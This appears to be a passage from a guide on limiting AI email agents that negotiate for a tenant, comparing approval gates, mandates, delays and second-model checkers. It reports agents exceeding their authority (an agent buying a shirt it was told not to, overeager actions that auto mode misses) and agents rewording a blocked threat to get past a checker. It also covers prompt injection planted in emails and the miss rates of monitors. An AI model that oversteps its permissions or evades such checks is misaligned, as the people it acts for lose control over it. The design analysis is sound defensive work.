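A software check can compare an address with a list, or an offer with the tenant's $900, without relying on the model's memory. But the check covers only requests that pass through it, and an agent that can also run commands or control a browser may have another way to send. For example, gog, OpenClaw's command-line tool for Gmail, has a switch that blocks sending but still allows drafts (gog documentation, 2026). An agent that writes the command itself could leave the switch out, so whoever sets up the agent has to apply the switch somewhere the agent can't change it.

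Credentials are the hardest limit for an agent to get around but also the least precise, because Gmail's permissions can't restrict it to emailing one landlord or rule out amounts under $900.

A developer can combine the last two approaches by splitting the credentials. The agent gets a token that can only read, and a separate gate program holds the token that can send. The gate checks each draft from the agent and either sends it or waits for the tenant. Even if the agent lost all its instructions, it couldn't get past the gate, provided it can't reach the gate's token. Nylas's *Set policies on an AI agent inbox* also puts the limits outside the model, partly in rules on Nylas's platform and partly in a small program that checks each outgoing message, because "you can't trust the model to police itself". Nylas sells the platform, but the Replit incident supports its reasoning.

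The designs below run from the one that leaves least to the agent to the one that leaves most.

| Design | What the tenant reads before it goes out | A bad message that could still go out |
|---|---|---|
| Draft-only | All 40 messages | One with an error the tenant overlooks |
| Approval of each message | All 40 messages | One the tenant approves by reflex |
| Rules on recipients, threads or types | The six consequential messages and some false alarms | "Thanks, Friday works", which could accept $800 |
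| Mandate | Messages that reach a limit | An admission that no limit covers |
| Delay with a cancel button | Whatever the tenant checks in time | One that leaves overnight |
| Periodic digest | Nothing | Any message, until the next digest |
| Second model | Messages the model refers to the tenant | One that both models misjudge |
| The agent's own decision to ask | Messages the agent has doubts about | A confident mistake |

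### Draft-only

In a draft-only setting, the agent can't send the landlord a reply overnight, whatever the landlord's email contains. Gmail has no permission that allows only drafting. The closest one on Google's list works only while the user is interacting with an add-on, so it would prevent the agent from drafting overnight as well as sending.

The limit therefore depends on the agent's maker, who can lift it. Before August 2026, Claude could only draft emails, though Google's consent screen already mentioned sending them. According to Fyxer, a company that sells an email assistant, Anthropic explained that it had not switched on the send function, which it later did. A tenant who wants a limit that a software update can't remove can give the agent permission only to read email, have it write drafts in the chat, and paste them into Gmail by hand. At half a minute per message, pasting adds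 20 minutes over 40 messages.

A project or company can also use written instructions to tell an agent to draft messages without sending them. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, offers its projects text for the instruction file that coding agents read. It tells an agent that needs something sent to write the text and "say that a person must send it". This instruction doesn't technically prevent an agent with a send tool from sending the message itself. The foundation advises projects to delete any rule they won't enforce.

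Draft-only setups fail mostly because drafts go unsent. If the tenant doesn't open the drafts folder for a week, the landlord hears nothing and the 14-day deadline passes without a follow-up. Drafts can also become outdated, since one written on Monday may answer a position that the landlord dropped on Wednesday, and the tenant has to notice this before sending it.

### Approving one exact message

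Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its network, describes an approval gate that can wait for months without keeping the agent running. Its sample code sends a reminder after four hours, alerts a manager after 24 hours and stops waiting after seven days. Cloudflare recommends showing every detail of the action, recording each decision, and asking for approval only for actions with real consequences, such as sending email.

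The tenant has no manager, so the gate needs another rule for when nobody answers. The safe rule is not to send, though replies will sometimes be late. The UT Austin lecture warns developers never to treat an unavailable operator as implied permission, and OpenClaw's command gate also blocks commands by default if it can't reach anyone.

The tenant's approval should cover only one exact message, with its wording, recipients and attachments fixed. If the tenant approves just "Reply to the landlord", the agent might reword the offer afterwards, include the landlord's lawyer by replying to all, or attach a close-up of the stain that was added to the photo folder after the tenant looked.

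UT Austin teaches a way to prevent this, which works as follows for an email:

1. The software prepares the complete message, with its text, its recipients and its attachments.
2. It computes a digest, a short code that changes if anything in the message changes.
3. The tenant reads the message, and the software ties the approval to that digest, to the tenant's identity and to a number that works only once.
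4. Just before sending, the software computes the digest again and refuses if it differs.
5. After sending, it keeps a receipt that records what went out and who approved it.

In the lecture's example, an approval expires 15 minutes after the tenant gives it, so the tenant can still take all evening to read the draft before approving it. The single-use number stops a software fault from sending the same acceptance twice.

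The digest alone doesn't protect the tenant if the landlord writes again. Suppose that at 6:00 pm the tenant approves an offer to settle for $1,000. At 6:01, before the offer is sent, the landlord agrees to return the full $1,200. The draft hasn't changed, so its digest still matches, and sending it could cost the tenant $200. The gate should also record the latest message in the thread when the tenant approves and, before sending, check that it is still the latest. If it isn't, the agent has to prepare a new draft. A gap of a second or so remains between the check and the send, but it matters little when people write a few emails a week.

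The design of some software could cause this mistake. When a user approves a paused action in Cloudflare's system for agents that write code, the code starts again and reuses the saved results of its earlier steps so that the agent doesn't do the same thing twice. But if one of those steps read the landlord's thread, the agent would continue with the old copy unless the developer added a fresh check.

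In OpenClaw, a shipping product, an approval covers the exact command and the folder it runs in, according to its *Exec approvals* document. OpenClaw also refuses to run a script that has changed since the user approved it, though it describes this file check as best-effort. The gate compares commands and files, so a new email from a landlord wouldn't invalidate an approval.

Approving an exact message also doesn't help a tenant who never sees it. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes how a reviewer let ChatGPT send an email in June 2026. The reviewer clicked "Details" to read the exact email and then clicked "Allow". Approval fatigue would probably lead many people to skip the first click. An approval screen for a dispute should show the full text and the names of the attachments as soon as it opens.

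### Rules about recipients, threads and message types

Nylas shows developers how to restrict an agent to an approved list of recipients. The software checks every outgoing message, blocks any message to an address not on the list, and caps how many messages the agent can send. In the deposit case, a list with only the landlord's address would stop the agent from writing to the new landlord or sending the photographs to a stranger. The list would barely inconvenience the tenant, but it would stop none of the six consequential messages because they all go to the landlord.

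Permission by thread has the same weakness. iClarified (2026) reported in October that ChatGPT could send texts through Apple's Messages app on a Mac. By default, the user approves each message and its recipients, but they can also choose "Always allow sending to this chat". OpenAI warns that this removes the final review. That setting makes sense for a chat with a sibling about dinner, but the landlord's thread mixes reminders with offers and threats, and choosing it in week 1 would approve all of them in advance.

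In a dispute, approval rules need to be based on the effect a message would have. Software could hold a draft for the tenant's approval when it detects an effect covered by those rules.

| Trigger | How software could detect it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A new recipient, including one copied in | Compare the addresses with a list | Available to developers |
| A changed offer | Extract sums and dates, and compare them with the last offer | Proposal |
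| A first threat | A word list, backed by a second model | Proposal, though developers can write such rules |
| A legal claim | A list of terms such as "court", "statute" and "lawyer" | Proposal, though developers can write such rules |
| An admission | A second model compares the draft with facts the tenant has marked private | Proposal |
| Rising hostility | Score each message and compare recent scores with early ones | Proposal |

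Most of these triggers can be built from existing parts. Google's judge model for developers can apply rules written in ordinary language, so a company could tell it to stop any email that threatens legal action. Some people instead write such triggers as instructions to the agent itself, which work only if the model follows them. OpenClaw Launchpad's *OpenClaw AGENTS.md Guide*, an unofficial collection of templates, tells the agent to flag any client who expresses frustration and to ask before handling billing.

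Detecting rising hostility requires comparing several messages. Suppose a second model scores the hostility of the agent's last seven emails from 0 to 10, and the scores are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. A rule that stops anything above 5 would stop none of them. A rule that compares the average of the last three (3.7) with the average of the first three (1.3) could hold the next draft once the difference passes 2. The software should score the landlord's messages too, since a landlord who has just become angry is more likely to seize on a careless sentence. Programs judge anger imperfectly, so the tenant would get some false alarms and would still need the rule on threats to catch politely worded threats.

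All of these triggers should be set to request approval in doubtful cases, according to the decision rule for selective approval. They would still miss replies such as "Thanks, Friday works". A crude remedy is to hold every reply to a message in which the landlord names a sum.

### A mandate the software can read

A rule like "Take nothing under $900" is hard to enforce because an email is free text. A filter that blocks numbers below 900 would miss "I could live with a bit less than that" and might block a reminder about flat 812.

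A more reliable design gives the agent a separate tool for offers. The agent supplies only an amount and a date, and the software checks them and writes the sentence that contains the offer. All other messages go through a tool that rejects any mention of money. The tenant's messages sound somewhat less natural, and a vague hint at a lower price could still get past the second tool.

The gate can also store the $900 limit without showing it to the agent. The agent knows only its opening demand and learns that it has reached the limit when the gate refuses an offer. An agent that has never seen the figure can't reveal it, even to a landlord who plants an instruction in an email. It also can't treat $900 as a target, which some agents did with their budgets in earlier experiments. It could still find the limit by trial and error, so the gate should stop the negotiation and call the tenant after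 the first refusal.

A floor doesn't stop an agent from gradually conceding towards it, as the agent in the earlier example did when it dropped from $1,200 to about $940 while the landlord conceded nothing. A gate that allowed a second concession only after the landlord had made one would have stopped that agent at $1,160. The gate can also enforce forbidden moves and stopping points when software can recognise them. Software can easily check a rule such as "stop when a new address joins the thread", but "stop if the landlord seems unwell" needs a model's judgement.

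The tenant mainly has to spend time writing the mandate and answering when the agent reaches a limit. The mandate's main weakness is that it doesn't cover what the tenant didn't foresee, such as the admission in week 2.

Payment companies are working on the related problem of proving what a user allowed. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop sees a valid access token, perhaps from a permission the user granted weeks earlier, but it doesn't see the instruction not to buy, which stays with the company that runs the agent. Luitel proposes turning the request into structured limits, showing them to the user for approval, and having the agent's provider sign a record that links the user, the agent and the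 task. The shop can then check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol puts part of this into practice with signed records that it calls mandates. In the version Google introduced in September 2025, a user who is present signs the exact contents of the shopping cart. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs limits in advance, such as a top price. The first is like approving one exact email, and the second is like setting limits for a whole negotiation. When Google launched its personal agent, Gemini Spark, Android Authority reported plans for Spark to buy things through the protocol, with users still approving high-stakes actions.

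A signature proves what the user authorised, but it prevents a bad purchase only if someone checks it before the purchase goes through. The shop and the payment service can do that for a payment. Email has no such check, because the landlord's mail program accepts whatever arrives. A signed mandate that the landlord could read would also reveal the $900 limit, which the tenant has reason to hide.

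The tenant could sign a narrower statement and show it to the landlord. It could say that the agent may discuss repairs and documents, but that no settlement binds the tenant until the tenant personally confirms it. Even an unsigned line saying this at the foot of each email might make it harder for the landlord to argue that "Friday works" reasonably looked like the tenant's acceptance, though the outcome would depend on local law.

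In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents authorised to act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do. Fortune notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require one verifiable chain of evidence from the user's request to the final result. In the deposit case, the sent folder already holds most of the evidence, but there is no dependable record of what the tenant had allowed.

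### Delays and digests

After their trading experiment, Zhu and colleagues proposed a veto window. Unlike an approval gate, it lets the message go out unless the tenant cancels it. Gmail's 30-second delay is too short for this, so the agent's software would have to hold the message itself and notify the tenant.

If the window is four hours and the tenant checks their phone about once every 12 hours, at no fixed time, they see only a third of the messages before they are sent. A longer window would let the tenant see more of them but would slow the negotiation. Under the bargaining model used earlier, adding four hours to an eight-hour reply time would lower the expected settlement from $950 to $940. Counting only the hours when the tenant is normally awake would prevent the worst case, in which a message waits from midnight to four in the morning and is then sent.

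The design works well for routine messages, where the tenant can safely ignore the notice. It works poorly for an admission, because missing the notification would have the same effect as consenting. As with approval, the software should check the thread again when the window closes and cancel the message if the landlord has written in the meantime.

With a digest, the agent sends messages on its own and the tenant receives a daily or weekly summary, so the tenant can't stop a message before it goes out. With 40 messages over six weeks, about seven would go out between weekly digests. If each weekly digest takes five minutes to read, the tenant spends half an hour on the whole dispute, compared with about two hours for approving every message.

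A weekly digest shows the tenant the messages side by side, which is the best way to notice drift. A useful digest would quote the agent's harshest sentence of the week and list each side's latest figure, any new claim of fact and any new recipient. The software should build it from the sent folder or the gate's receipts, not from the agent's own account. The digest can't take back an admission the agent has already made, but the tenant can use it to tighten the mandate for the following week.

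### A second model in the tenant's place

Auto mode in Claude Code is the best-documented example of a model approving actions in place of the user. Some actions, such as reading a file, go ahead automatically. For the others, a separate model reads the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, then decides whether to approve it. This model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't sway its decision. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, so text planted there can't mislead it directly.

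The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favors blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews it again with written reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
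| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms but lets more bad actions through. The 17 percent figure matters most for a dispute because it comes from cases in which an agent exceeded its authority while trying to help. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

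In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. In the deposit case, a checking model could make the same mistake if the tenant approved an offer of $1,100 in week 4 and the agent offered $1,000 in week 5.

Auto mode's later results look better. In the experiment where testers refused 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped six that it had allowed, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then tested it with artificial attacks. It missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the check. Anthropic warns that this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary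 use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Two of Anthropic's other comparisons are weak evidence for auto mode. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In the other comparison, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09 percent succeeded on average without it, which left little room for improvement.

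All of these figures come from coding. An email checker with the same design wouldn't see the landlord's messages, so it would read "Thanks, Friday works" without the sentence about $800 that gives the reply its meaning. Letting it read the landlord's emails would expose it to whatever the landlord had planted in them. As a compromise, ordinary software could pass the checker a few facts, such as the landlord's latest figure and whether the last email contained an offer.

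Even a mediocre second model could be worth having as a checker, because it takes little of the tenant's time. With the error rates and losses assumed earlier, and ignoring false alarms, it would match the $104 total for selective approval if it checked all 40 messages and caught 60 percent of the bad ones. The tenant could also use it alongside their own review.

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In programming, the alternative is often safer, but an agent handling a dispute could make the same threat in politer words.

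A checker handles this better if it can also refer messages to the user. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends a setting for coding agents that sends unfamiliar commands to a reviewing model, which refers any it can't safely approve to a person. In the deposit dispute, the tenant should see any blocked threat or admission, and the reason for the block, before the agent may try again. Claude Code users can also list actions that auto mode must never allow, even on request. An email agent could have a similar rule, such as "never accept a settlement".

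### Leaving the question to the agent

The loosest design has no gate, so the agent can send any message, and only its instructions cover when it should ask first. For example, a Gmail skill on OpenClaw's public hub gives an agent instructions for sending email with a command, including the caution "confirm with the user before executing". That caution does not block the command if the agent skips the confirmation.

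Letting the agent decide when to ask takes the tenant's time only when it does ask, and a capable model can detect things that no list of triggers would contain. For example, it might infer that the landlord's question about "the dog" implies a breach of the lease, and check with the tenant before answering. But the agent decides whether to ask using the same judgement that might be wrong about the message. In AuthorizationBench, agents consulted the user in fewer than a third of runs. The agent's questions are therefore a useful addition to the stricter designs but a weak replacement for them.

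### What four products do by default

Late in 2026 the makers of four widely used agents describe four different defaults for outgoing email.

| Product | What happens by default | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Low-risk actions go ahead; for an email, ChatGPT may ask first or refuse | OpenAI's software |
| Claude with manual approval | Claude asks before each send, reply or forward | Anthropic's software |
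| Claude in Auto mode | Claude sends unless an automated check flags the message or the user's organisation requires approval | An automated check |
| Gemini Spark | Spark is meant to ask before sending | Google doesn't specify |
| OpenClaw | The agent sends what the user asked for and asks about other outgoing messages | An instruction to the model |

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels, from asking before every action, even reading, to allowing everything. The default is "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI lists sending an email as an example of an action that "may require additional review". Most users will therefore probably see a request before an email goes out, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee one. Users with some personal accounts can choose "Always allow" for later actions, except those that need extra safety review. Members of managed workspaces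 don't have that option.

In late October, Anthropic's Gmail help page said that Claude asks by default before sending each email. Anthropic then began making Auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and by late November the page limited that statement to sessions "outside Auto mode". A paying tenant who opens a new session may therefore be in Auto mode without having chosen it. According to Anthropic, the menu beside the chat box in Claude's desktop app and browser extension shows the current mode. The menu also offers "Skip", which removes the automated check as well. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* advises users to keep approval on, and following that advice now requires checking the menu first.

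Google's agent, Gemini Spark, is an experimental product that isn't available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes Spark as "designed to ask" for confirmation before it sends communications, but adds that its safeguards don't guarantee protection. Google also warns that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, the user may not be able to stop an unintended action. It advises against scheduling tasks that involve sensitive information or actions. That seems to include a dispute over money, although a tenant would want to schedule work on a dispute that lasts six weeks.

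In July 2026, OpenClaw's standard instruction file told agents to ask before sending emails or doing anything else that "leaves the machine". By late November, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* told them to do "anything the user asked for" without asking, including sending emails, and to check only before sending messages the user had not requested. The change removes needless questions when somebody says "email Sam that I'm running late". But a tenant who writes "get my deposit back" has arguably asked for all 40 messages the agent sends, including the offer and the threat.

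Both versions are text that the model reads from a file the user can edit. OpenClaw's software gate for commands is off by default when the agent runs directly on the user's computer. A tenant who wants the July behaviour has to restore the old wording. The model can ignore that wording, so a tenant who wants the rule to hold regardless also has to turn on the gate.

A tenant can test whether an agent asks for approval before sending email by having it write to another address they own. If it asks, the approval step works for that message. If it sends the email immediately, it may still stop an offer to the landlord, because the product might sort messages by risk and let harmless ones through. The tenant can check for this by repeating the test with a message to the same address that offers to settle an invented dispute for $500.
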